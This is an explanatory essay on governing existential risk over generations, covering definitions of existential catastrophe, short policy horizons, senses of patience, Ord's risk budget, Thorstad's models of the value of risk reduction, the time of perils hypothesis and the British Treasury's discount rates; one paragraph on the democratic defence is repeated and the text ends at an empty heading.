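# Governing existential risk over generations: time horizons, patience and the representation of future people

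## Existential risk, policy cycles and what patience means

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The clearest example is human extinction. Writers on the subject worry most about human-made dangers, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Political philosophers, economists and political scientists study how to govern these risks over generations. Voters choose governments for a few years at a time, and governments plan their spending a few years further, but the danger has to stay low for as long as there are people, a condition that the philosopher Toby Ord calls existential security. In response to this mismatch of timescales, many want societies to look generations ahead, to be more patient, and to give people not yet born some kind of voice,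 which are separate demands with different justifications.

### Existential and global catastrophes

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* lists extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a permanent dystopia as the ways humanity could lose its potential, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) had defined existential risk in much the same way, as the risk that intelligent life that began on Earth dies out early or suffers a lasting and drastic loss of what it could become.

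Extinction alone would be a poor test of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually anyway, if only because the universe runs down, so extinction can be a catastrophe only if it comes too soon. Some outcomes would also be about as bad even if people survived. Her examples include a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

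A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. Authors differ over how large the share must be. Suppose a nuclear war killed 99% of the world's population, leaving some 80 million people. If their descendants rebuilt cities, sciences and governments over the following centuries, the war would have been a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If advanced civilisation never re-emerged and the descendants lived at subsistence level until they died out, it would have been existential. Bostrom thinks one might expect people to rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one needs to explain what would stop them. No direct evidence supports this presumption, since no global collapse has ever happened.

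In a passage that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a greater difference between the first two outcomes. Parfit believed the difference between the last two is greater, because only killing everyone would end a human history that might otherwise last another billion years.

Permanence makes a disaster existential, but the people who live through it cannot observe that it is permanent. Greaves notes that even an observer writing shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that the regime would last. Governments have to act in advance, on probabilities, and cannot expect to learn from events which kind of disaster they were facing.

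US law defines "existential risk" more narrowly, limiting it to outcomes that would result in human extinction (US Code, 2022). It defines global catastrophic risk, without specifying a death toll, as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Under these definitions, a permanent world tyranny would be a catastrophic risk but not an existential one.

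### The horizons of policy

Most legislatures sit for four or five years. In *Four-year parliamentary terms*, Sheppard finds that just over half of 186 countries with active legislatures have five-year terms and 40% have four-year terms. Six have three-year terms and two have two-year terms. Ridley-Castle (2023), in *Short, long, or in-between*, lists terms of two years for the US House of Representatives, four for the German Bundestag and five for India's Lok Sabha. The time for carrying out policy is shorter than the term. Sheppard reports that Australian politicians and commentators describe their three-year term as a year of getting organised, a year of implementation and a year of campaigning.

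Davis (2026) links New Zealand's three-year term to a pattern of short-termism, in which policy gives later consequences less weight than can be justified. He was writing after a plan for a referendum on a four-year term had fallen through. The extra year might have mattered a good deal to ministers, but it probably would have done little to keep existential risk low for centuries.

Budget plans cover slightly longer periods than election cycles. According to the OECD's *Medium-term and top-down budgeting*, 26 of the 36 member countries that answered a 2023 survey set multi-year spending ceilings, 25 of them for three to five years. In 14 of the 26, the ceilings are only indicative beyond the coming budget year. The US Congressional Budget Office's baseline projections cover an unusually long period by this standard, the current year and the next ten (CBO 2026).

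The British government estimates the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years in its national register of serious risks, but uses two years for malicious threats such as cyber attacks because they change faster (UK Government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). The choice of period affects how large a risk looks. The register's lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2%. A natural hazard with a 0.1% chance of striking in five years would fall in that band, but if the rate held steady, it would have about a 2% chance of striking within a century. Officials also plan around a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out the highly unlikely extremes where existential risks mostly lie.

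Some official work looks further ahead. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- to long-term risks and was the government's first assessment dedicated to such risks. Congress requires the US Secretary of Homeland Security to report every ten years on global catastrophic and existential risk, with expert estimates for the next 30 years, or roughly one generation.

Düvel and Schmidt (2026), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, define a long-term problem as a very undesirable outcome that people can foresee today and could avoid, but that will appear only or mainly after about 20 years or more. An outcome counts as foreseeable if scientists can put a probability on it or if it occurs in some plausible scenario. The 20-year threshold is a round number, and its exact value matters little. Twenty years is four full terms of a five-year parliament and about twice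 the period covered by the American budget projections.

Whether existential risks fit the definition of a long-term problem depends on whether one goes by the date of the event or the date of the losses. A nuclear war could begin next week, which makes it a present problem by the first measure. But most of the loss in an existential catastrophe, as Greaves stresses, is spread over the whole future that would otherwise have followed. By the second measure, then, no problem is more long-term. Prevention is long-term on either measure, because a government that avoids the war this year has to avoid it again the next.

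A distant problem does not always require a long programme of government action. Düvel and Schmidt reserve the term "long-term governance" for strategic, consistent and coherent policy over an extended period, and they give decaying bridges as an example of a long-term problem that can be solved without it. A country could let its bridges crumble and then replace them within a few years at great expense. Regular maintenance would be cheaper and safer, but the late repair would work. They argue that late action would not work for climate change, because tipping points are irreversible and solutions take a long time to research and put in place. Late action cannot reverse extinction either, so only precautions can be delayed. A society may put off building a defence if it has good reason to think that it can finish before the threat arrives.

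### People without a vote

Elections leave out several groups of people affected by long-term problems, and an argument that works for one group may fail for another. Children cannot vote, but they are living, identifiable people with interests, and they can expect on average to live at least as long as the generation now dying. Düvel and Schmidt treat children's claims as evident. "Future generations" means people not yet born. A few of them, such as a baby due next month, will be born whatever governments decide, but the existence of the rest depends on present choices. An energy or transport policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after enough decades the population consists of different individuals from those who would otherwise have lived. The non-identity problem is the puzzle of how the policy could harm people who would not have existed without it. In the case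 of existential risk, present choices may also determine whether anyone is born at all.

Much of the recent interest in future people comes from longtermism. Weak longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is *a* key moral priority of our time, while strong longtermism says it is *the* key priority.

Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, set out the usual argument, which has three premises: that people in the far future matter morally, that there may be a great many of them, and that people today can predictably affect how well the long-run future goes. (This is Andreas Schmidt; Düvel's co-author is Michael Schmidt.) They cite a comparatively cautious estimate of 100 trillion expected future people, or about 10,000 for each person alive today. They think the argument is stronger for institutions than for individuals, because a state has far more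 money and power than any donor, its laws can shape a society for centuries, and nobody expects it to favour family and friends.

### Three senses of patience

Patience can mean sustained effort for the benefit of later people. Some proposals for storing nuclear waste, for example, require permanent upkeep, and the staff working in any one decade would see very little of the benefit.

By contrast, economists and philosophers often use "patience" to mean giving equal weight to later benefits. A person who is patient in this sense has no pure time preference, which means they never count a benefit for less only because it comes later. A health ministry would qualify if it valued a life that its research will save in 2126 as highly as a life that it will save this year. Trammell (2020) uses this meaning in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, which studies a donor who shares a cause with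 funders who have a different time preference.

In ordinary speech, patience more often means waiting before acting or spending. A donor who puts money into a fund for use decades from now is patient in this sense. *The emerging school of patient longtermism* includes this kind of saving among the things a longtermist might do today.

These meanings are easily confused, especially giving future people equal weight and waiting to spend. Two officials might both value a life in 2126 as highly as a life this year. One believes that the danger of extinction will peak in the next decade and spends the whole budget now. The other saves because she expects worse dangers, and better knowledge of how to meet them, in about fifty years. They care equally about the future but disagree about the facts. Trammell's paper allows for both choices, since its balance between spending and investing depends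 on costs and interest rates as well as on time preference. Even people who take the case for saving seriously want to spend something now, usually on AI safety and other work against existential risk.

Waiting can also come from caring too little about the future. A minister who looks no further than the next election may put off a flood barrier year after year, but he is patient only in the sense that he waits. Sustained effort does not require giving future lives the same weight as present ones. Someone who valued future lives half as much could still support the upkeep of a waste store if enough lives depended on it.

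Barrett and Schmidt use "patient" in yet another sense, to describe political reformers. "Urgent" reformers want institutions with good long-run effects that can start work as soon as possible. "Patient" reformers care more about where institutions eventually end up and accept that getting there may be slow, so they combine sustained effort with some willingness to wait for results. Both may care about the next million years, so a reformer with a very long time horizon can still want to act very soon. Barrett and Schmidt say that urgency becomes more attractive the more one believes that people now have an unusual degree of control over the long-run future.

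### Claims that need separate arguments

Düvel and Schmidt argue deductively that a liberal democracy has a duty to engage in long-term governance if all their premises hold. The premises are that people without a vote, including future people, have or will have basic rights that matter for decisions now; that long-term problems threaten those rights; that in some cases only long-term governance can protect them; and that such governance is feasible and its burdens proportionate. They leave open the empirical question of whether anything less than long-term governance would be enough, and they allow that no problem may turn out to meet their conditions.

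The case for governing existential risk over generations has a similar structure, with three main claims in it.

One claim is that people must manage existential risk for many generations. This is a claim about whether the danger persists, and it would be false if a single burst of effort could end the danger for good. A person could accept it without any special concern for people not yet born, because an extinction in any given year would kill everyone alive at the time.

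The moral claim is that future people's interests count. Almost everyone accepts some version of this claim, but the versions differ greatly in what they imply about extinction, which would leave no future people to suffer from it. Greaves describes an ongoing dispute over whether early extinction would be enormously bad, or even bad at all. The answer depends partly on whether it counts as a loss if good future lives never begin.

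The political claim is that institutions should represent future people. Alemanno, in *Long-term Risks and Future Generations*, separates the question of why future generations should count, which he leaves to philosophers, from the question of how policymakers can take them into account. A further question is whether representation is the right means. Building codes protect tenants who are not yet born, though no one speaks for those tenants when officials write the codes. Barrett and Schmidt list the representation of future generations as one of several broad approaches, alongside better decision-making in general and a wider circle of moral concern. Representation also raises a problem that the other two claims do not. A body strong enough to protect people a century from now will limit what voters can decide in the meantime, and those voters may object that each generation is entitled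 to govern itself. Düvel and Schmidt call this objection serious and answer only that such sovereignty does not automatically outweigh the basic rights of later people, and that each case needs weighing.

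## Why risk must be kept low in every century

If existential risk recurs every century, humanity must survive it each time. Suppose the risk is r in each century, and surviving one century does not change the odds in the next. The probability of surviving n centuries is then (1 − r)^n, which approaches zero as n grows for any fixed r above zero.

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed the same in every century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, state this as an 84% risk over a thousand years.

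Now suppose people halve the risk in the first century, to one in twelve, and it then returns to one in six. The chance of surviving all ten centuries rises only to about 18%. If people halve the risk in every century, the chance is about 42%, because each halving multiplies the chance of survival by 1.1 and ten of them multiply it by about 2.6. Each halving also adds more when other centuries halve their risk too. Halving the risk in the first century adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of surviving the millennium if no later century does the same, and 3.8 points if the next nine all do.

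The one-in-six estimate is dated. *The Precipice Revisited* reassesses the main dangers almost four years after Ord's book came out. Ord thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen because the worst emissions paths and the most extreme warming had become less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen, with the war in Ukraine, the decay of arms control and a collapse in funding for work on nuclear peace. He also described how a race to build advanced AI had spread to the world's largest companies. A minister still cited the old estimate in a May 2026 lecture published on the Australian Treasury (2026) website, presenting it as the odds of human extinction, although Ord's figure also covers collapse and dystopia.

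Even at a lower estimate, the risk accumulates over enough centuries. At 2% per century, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving ten centuries but only a 13% chance of surviving a hundred.

Adding up risk over a very long period can also make an enormous task look small. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support 10^16 more lives over the next billion years, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this calculation applies only to a cut in the total risk over the whole billion years. He points out that even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of around two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than pessimists' estimates for this century. People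 alive now can affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but they have little control over the risk a million centuries from now. Thorstad therefore wants to treat existential risk as a problem of coordination between generations.

### Existential security and the risk budget

Ord's goal of existential security requires humanity to bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it, so that the total risk over all time stays small. He compares that total to a "risk budget", a non-renewable resource that the generations have to share. The goal does not require zero risk, which he considers impossible to reach and perhaps counterproductive to attempt.

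His numerical example starts from a risk of 1% per century. If the risk stayed there, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is only 5% of the time it has survived so far. If it instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90%, however many centuries passed. This is because the falling percentages never add up to more than 10%, whereas a constant 1% reaches that total after ten centuries and continues to add to it.

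In this example, the first ten centuries use about 65% of the budget, leaving the rest for all later centuries. Equal shares are possible only if the future has an end date, and they would be tiny. A 10% budget spread over a million years allows a risk of about one in 100,000 per century. A single century at one in six exceeds the entire budget, so if Ord's estimate was anywhere near right, the risks people are taking now leave none of it for later generations.

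Risk can keep falling without ever greater effort, because some actions reduce risk in many centuries at once. Ord's examples are researching existential risks and how to deal with them, building institutions to investigate and manage them, and making civilisation more prudent and patient. If each century inherits knowledge and safeguards from the one before, the same amount of work can produce a lower risk each time. New dangers may also stop appearing if technology eventually reaches a limit. Ord also wants people to deal with immediate threats, because humanity has to survive long enough to build the lasting safeguards.

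In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán uses "persistence" to mean how long a measure keeps reducing risk. A law restricting computing power for AI might have a persistence of five years if the next government overturns it, while a space shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

### What a safer century is worth

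How much a society should give up for safety depends on the value of the centuries that safety makes possible, which the survival figures do not measure. Thorstad addresses this question in *High risk, low reward*, starting with a model he takes from Ord and calls the Simple Model. In this model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk, r, and every catastrophe causes extinction, after which there is no more value.

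The chance of getting through the present century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through the next one as well is (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a government cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, and the risk in each later century stays at r. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, or v/r in total. Multiplying the two gives fr × v/r = fv, so the value of the cut does not depend on r. A higher risk gives the government more to prevent but leaves less of a future to protect, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

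On the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth a tenth of a century, whether the starting risk is 20% or 2%. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century. Reducing existential risk therefore lacks astronomical value on this model, contrary to the view Thorstad criticizes, which puts its value far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. The value may still be large by ordinary standards, since a tenth of a century is ten years of life for everyone in the world. Thorstad accepts that work on existential risk could turn out to be quite valuable.

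The pessimists' case is weaker if the cut is measured in percentage points, because a one-point cut is worth less when risk is higher. Cutting risk from 2% to 1% is worth half a century, while cutting it from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century.

The result also changes if later centuries are worth more than this one, perhaps because more people will be alive or because they will live better. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. At a risk of 0.2%, the cut is worth 50 centuries in the first case and almost 50,000 in the second. So growth can make reducing risk astronomically valuable, but mainly for people who already think the risk is low.

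Population growth is not a safe assumption either. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. At that rate, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Few people would then be left to benefit from protections that lasted thousands of years. Any forecast over such a period is fragile, and this one would be wrong if fertility recovered in the next several centuries.

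### Measures that last

Thorstad then lets an action cut the risk by a fraction f in every century, which is the best case for lasting institutions. The value of this action is f/(1 − f) × v/r. At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, about 5.6 times as much as a one-off cut of the same size, which is worth a tenth of a century. A permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries, 50 times as much as the one-off cut, which is worth nine-tenths of a century. Even 45 centuries is not an astronomical value.

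Thorstad also doubts that anyone can achieve permanent cuts. He says institutions founded now might last several centuries, but it is hard to imagine them or their descendants still working in millions of years. The formula shows how much longevity matters. At a risk of 20% per century, an institution that cuts the risk by a tenth and survives for five centuries delivers 63% of the value of a permanent one, because humanity will probably not survive to benefit from most of the later protection. At a risk of 1% per century, five centuries deliver only about 4% of the permanent value. Thorstad's doubt therefore matters most where the overall risk is already low, which is also where lasting institutions have the most to offer.

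Thorstad calculates the difference in cost by reworking a biosecurity estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. He adds the other dangers humanity faces, with a total risk of 20% per century. On the highest of the three original estimates of biological risk, the programme costs $50 to $200 per year of life saved if the cut lasts for the whole million years in the model, and $250 to $1,000 if it lasts one century. His benchmark, taken from the best global health programmes, is about $100, so whether the cut is permanent could decide whether the programme is a better use of money than global health. On the other two estimates, though, even a permanent cut costs thousands of dollars per year of life saved.

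Muñoz Morán works in years, which covers the cases between one century and forever. With constant risk and value, a measure that lasts 50 years is worth nearly ten times as much as one that lasts five, but extending a measure from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by less than half. The report gives reasons to doubt that the effects of many real measures last beyond 50 years. Political or technological change tends to weaken them, and given enough time somebody else would probably have done something similar. If that is right, the most useful improvement for many policies may be a modest one, such as getting a law to survive the next few changes of government.

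### The time of perils

The need for permanent vigilance would be weaker if humanity could reach a safe state and stay there. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives this period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets inventing ways to destroy themselves. In his account, some limit what they do and survive, while others perish.

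Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is the best way to combine a high estimate of present risk with an astronomical value for reducing it. In his model, the risk is r for N perilous centuries and much lower afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V(safe),

where V(safe) is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first part is always less than v. The second part, which can be very large, is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future. It shrinks quickly as N grows, because people who survive this century still have to survive all the other perilous ones.

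The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with r at 20%. The results are measured in centuries like the present one.

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should do almost anything to get through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens, and might as well enjoy the time left.

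If the perilous period is short, a one-off measure can be worth a great deal, and the case for governing risk over hundreds of generations looks weaker. But that depends on what makes the later period safe, because if the safety comes from institutions, someone has to maintain them.

**Wisdom and world government.** Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise enough to handle it. Ord hopes it will mature and acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail, so he examines some of the virtues himself. A united world would care about everyone's safety, whereas each country now looks after its own citizens. But many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, and for them unity would make reducing risk at most twenty times as important. He thinks the hypothesis needs a much bigger change. He accepts that commissioners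 and citizens' assemblies for future generations can make political systems more patient, but doubts that they can get people to sacrifice a great deal for the far future. Voters might well reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

Jebari and Adler reply with a more specific political mechanism, a "world system of governance". They mean global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation easier. These could range from a voluntary union to a world state. Much of the benefit would come from ending arms races, in which governments have often neglected safety. The Soviet bioweapons programme, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. Thorstad's factor of twenty covers only how much more a united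 world would care about reducing risk. It leaves out that a united world would also have less reason to create the risks that come from competition between rival powers.

Jebari and Adler argue that several theories of international relations predict such a system. Alexander Wendt, one of the theorists they discuss, guesses that a world state will arrive within about 200 years. That is a very long-range forecast, and Jebari and Adler concede that the size of the reduction in risk is hard to predict. They also consider only extinction. A world state might reduce that risk but raise another existential risk, because it could become a permanent tyranny, which Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe. Even if all went well, people would have to maintain the world state for as long as dangerous weapons remained possible.

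**Wealth.** The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that economic growth could end the time of perils. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Risk would rise at first and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about technology. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous, since the means to deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could be used to send one towards it. The result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer to leave the cost to others, and elections reward quick results.

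Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stagnation is not safe if a risky technology already exists. Faster technological development can then reduce total risk by bringing forward both safety technologies and the wealth to pay for them. They find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. An earlier version of the paper's abstract describes risk as rising and then falling with the level of technology, which partly answers Thorstad's first objection. It also says that sufficiently extreme policy failures could cancel the benefit, so his point about bad spending decisions still matters. On this account, the safe period lasts only while rich societies keep paying for safety, and a budget that future governments can cut each year is a weak guarantee that they will.

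**Space and new technology.** Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from a supervolcano or an asteroid strike on Earth. But Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand per century, and Thorstad sees little reason to think that a settlement on Mars would be safe from a hostile AI or an engineered pathogen. Settlements around distant stars might be far enough away, but they are many millennia off. According to the reference article *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology would make people immune to natural disasters. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), however, thinks in *Extinction of the human species* that further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible.

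Thorstad leaves aside the major argument that advanced AI might end the perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage all the other risks. An online reply to him, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, takes this possibility seriously and adds that AI may be a different kind of danger from nuclear war. Nuclear war remains possible for as long as the weapons exist, whereas humanity may go through the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. If so, counting its risk again in every century would exaggerate the danger. One-off measures suit such a transition if they are ready in time, but they do much less to reduce a standing danger such as nuclear war.

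### How much a small chance of safety counts

Nobody knows the risk per century, and this uncertainty alone makes long survival more likely than a constant average risk suggests. Suppose someone thinks the true rate is equally likely to be one in six or one in a thousand. The average is about 8%, and at a constant 8% humanity would have almost no chance of lasting 100 centuries. But if the true rate is the lower one, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting that long, so the overall chance is about 45%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes the general point and gives a 5% or 10% chance, based only on the writer's judgement, that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

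The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that showing the time of perils hypothesis is probably false does not show that the expected stakes are low, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes can be enough to make them high. Thorstad's own table supports this. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, a 10% cut in risk now is worth 160 centuries. A 1% credence in that scenario contributes 1.6 centuries to the expected value, sixteen times what the Simple Model gives for the same cut. With a credence of one in 100,000, the contribution is negligible.

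The dispute is therefore about how much credence the hypothesis deserves. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, says that the versions that produce the largest values combine several strong claims. Risk must be very high now, fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and then stay low without exception for a million years or more. He would not assume that this combination has a probability anywhere near 1%. People can always think up futures with enormous stakes, including terrible ones, and he wants evidence before giving any of them a significant probability. He also warns against defending every doubtful premise by giving it a small probability, since several small probabilities multiplied together soon become minute.

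Chappell answered in the comments that his point was about how expected value works, and that Thorstad's paper had only called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive. He is right, since an inconclusive argument can still justify a 1% credence, which would matter a lot on the figures above. But his 1% was an illustration, and someone who starts with a far lower credence has no reason to adopt it.

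A reader of Chappell's essay also objected that anyone who gives the hypothesis a 10% chance seems committed to believing that the risk of extinction in, say, the 50th century will be absurdly tiny. The reader later withdrew the objection after working out that the risk need only be inversely proportional to the number of centuries survived, so it could still be one in a thousand in the thousandth century. The expected length of the future would then be infinite, but humanity would not have existential security in Ord's sense. The risks would add up without limit, so humanity would eventually go extinct.

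### If the perils return

A safe period might also end. Muñoz Morán models "great filters", periods of unusually high risk separated by calmer ones. A civilisation that survives advanced AI might later have to escape a dying sun or deal with hostile aliens. The time of perils is the special case with only one filter.

With constant value, a measure that cuts risk by 0.01% for 500 years is worth less if there are two filters (0.17 years of life for the whole world) than if there is one (0.21 years). A measure that lasts 2,000 years is worth more with two filters (0.38 years) than with one (0.31 years), presumably because it is still working when the second filter arrives. Few policies are likely to last that long if Muñoz Morán is right about the 50-year limit. People who expect the perils to return would then have to rely on each generation to renew its protections, including during long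 calm periods when the danger seems to have passed.

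## How discount rates shrink the distant future

A government that keeps up its defences through a long calm period pays for them every year, while many of the benefits go to people who live much later. To compare the two, officials adjust for inflation and then apply a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a government reduces the value of future costs and benefits. At a rate of 3.5%, a benefit of £100 that arrives next year counts as about £97 today. The reduction compounds, so the same benefit counts as only £36 if it arrives in 30 years.

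The British Treasury used a discount rate of 3.5% from 2003 until October 2026, set out in the Green Book, its manual for appraising public projects. The Treasury published its reasons for each term in the rate, so readers can see how much of the discounting came from impatience and how much from other things.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists call the formula behind the rate the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force before the October change, it amounts to

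r = δ + L + μg

Here r is the discount rate and δ is pure time preference, which the Treasury set at 0.5%. L is an allowance of 1% for catastrophes and other unpredictable risks. The growth rate of consumption per person, g, is 2%. The parameter μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they get richer, and the Treasury set it at 1. This gives r = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%.

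The growth term is the largest. Suppose the value of an extra pound to someone who consumes an amount c is proportional to 1/c^μ. If consumption grows at a rate g, that value falls by roughly μ times g each year. With μ at 1 and growth of 2% a year, the average person consumes twice as much after about 35 years, and an extra pound does them half as much good as it would today. After 125 years, the average person consumes nearly twelve times as much, and an extra pound does about a twelfth as much good.

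Someone with no pure time preference can accept all of this, because the same reasoning favours taxing the rich to help the poor. But the reasoning holds only if growth continues. If a disaster left people in 2076 with half of today's consumption, an extra pound would do them twice as much good as it does people now, and the growth term would give more weight to benefits they receive.

Pure time preference alone would discount a loss of £1,000 billion 125 years from now to £536 billion. The catastrophe allowance alone would discount it to £288 billion, and the growth term alone to £84 billion. Philosophers have argued mostly about pure time preference, but most of the discounting would remain if the Treasury dropped it.

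### A loss in year 125

According to HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025), the Treasury's discount rate fell from 3.5% to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that, and since 2018 the calculation had stopped at 125 years.

Suppose a disaster would cost £1,000 billion in year 125. Discounting at 3.5% for the first 30 years reduces the loss to £356 billion. Discounting at 3.0% for the next 45 years reduces it to £94 billion, and at 2.5% for the last 50 years to about £27 billion. Under these rules, a government should pay at most £27 billion today to be certain of preventing the disaster. If the disaster had only a 1% chance of happening, the limit would be £270 million.

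The same loss in year 126 counted as nothing. If the 2.5% rate had continued for another year, the loss would have counted as almost £27 billion, so the drop to zero came entirely from the cut-off. The cut-off matters more than the rate for existential risk, because most of what an existential catastrophe would destroy lies more than 125 years away.

The Treasury discounted effects on health and life at a lower rate than financial effects, starting at 1.5% and falling to about 1.1% after year 75. It left out the growth term on the grounds that an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. Health losses worth £1,000 billion in year 125 therefore counted as about £211 billion, nearly eight times as much as a financial loss of the same size. The catastrophe allowance made up two-thirds of the initial 1.5%.

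### Pure time preference

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey rejected pure time preference, the discounting of later enjoyments merely because they are later. He called it ethically indefensible and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination", though he included a discount rate in some of his calculations. The economist Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit developed the case in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), arguing that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. They accept that later effects may be less certain or may fall on richer people, but argue that a government should then discount for the uncertainty or the wealth directly, because neither changes at a fixed percentage each year.

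Even a low discount rate has extreme effects over long periods. At 0.5% a year, one death today counts as much as about 147 deaths a thousand years from now, or more than 60 billion deaths five thousand years from now.

One defence of discounting appeals to special duties. Parents may put their own children before strangers, and perhaps a generation may put its children and grandchildren before remote descendants. This could justify giving less weight to people in 2200 than to people in 2050, but not a weight that shrinks for ever. People born 500 and 1,000 years from now are equally strangers to us, yet a 0.5% discount rate gives the nearer group twelve times as much weight. Cowen and Parfit also deny that special duties excuse inflicting grave harm on strangers. Their reply is stronger against a country that builds dangerous weapons than against one that neglects to track asteroids, because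 the second fails to prevent harm rather than inflicting it.

The democratic defence holds that a government spends its citizens' money and should follow their preferences, including their impatience. Those preferences are hard to measure. In the *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) found few good estimates and kept the rate for impatience at 0.5%, based on the best available evidence and expert opinion. People's impatience about their own lives is also poor evidence of how they would weigh other people's lives. Someone who would rather have a holiday this year than next year need not think that a death in 2126 matters less than a death in 2026. Cowen and Parfit add that what a government should do when voters are impatient is a separate question from whether the voters are right. The democratic defence is therefore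 a better argument for limiting what officials may do without public support than for citizens being impatient on later people's behalf.

The democratic defence is therefore a better argument for limiting what officials may do without public support than for citizens being impatient on later people's behalf.

A third line of defence starts from opportunity cost. Money invested today earns a return, so a government that spends £100 billion to prevent a £1,000 billion loss in year 125 might have done better to invest the money and compensate the victims. Cowen and Parfit reply that this works only if someone really does set up the fund and keep it going for 125 years, and only for losses that money can make good. No fund can compensate people for extinction. The argument also concerns returns on investment, so it supports discounting without supporting pure time preference. (Whether donors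 should save for later on similar grounds is a separate matter.)

The economist Kenneth Arrow worried that giving every generation equal weight would demand too much of the present one. If a sacrifice today brings a small benefit in every later year, the benefits add up without limit and can outweigh almost any sacrifice. Cowen and Parfit would limit how much the present generation must sacrifice, rather than discount the benefits. Their solution seems better, because a discount rate also reduces the weight given to distant harms that we could prevent with very little sacrifice.

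The Treasury's position was mixed. Its guidance cited the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change for the view that pure time preference is indefensible when a decision involves large and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. For projects with effects beyond 50 years, the Treasury therefore told officials to repeat the calculation with the rate of pure time preference (δ) set to zero. The loss in year 125 then has a present value of £46 billion instead of £27 billion. The table for this second calculation also extended past the 125-year limit, and gave a £1,000 billion loss in year 300 a present value of £3.5 billion.

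### The catastrophe allowance

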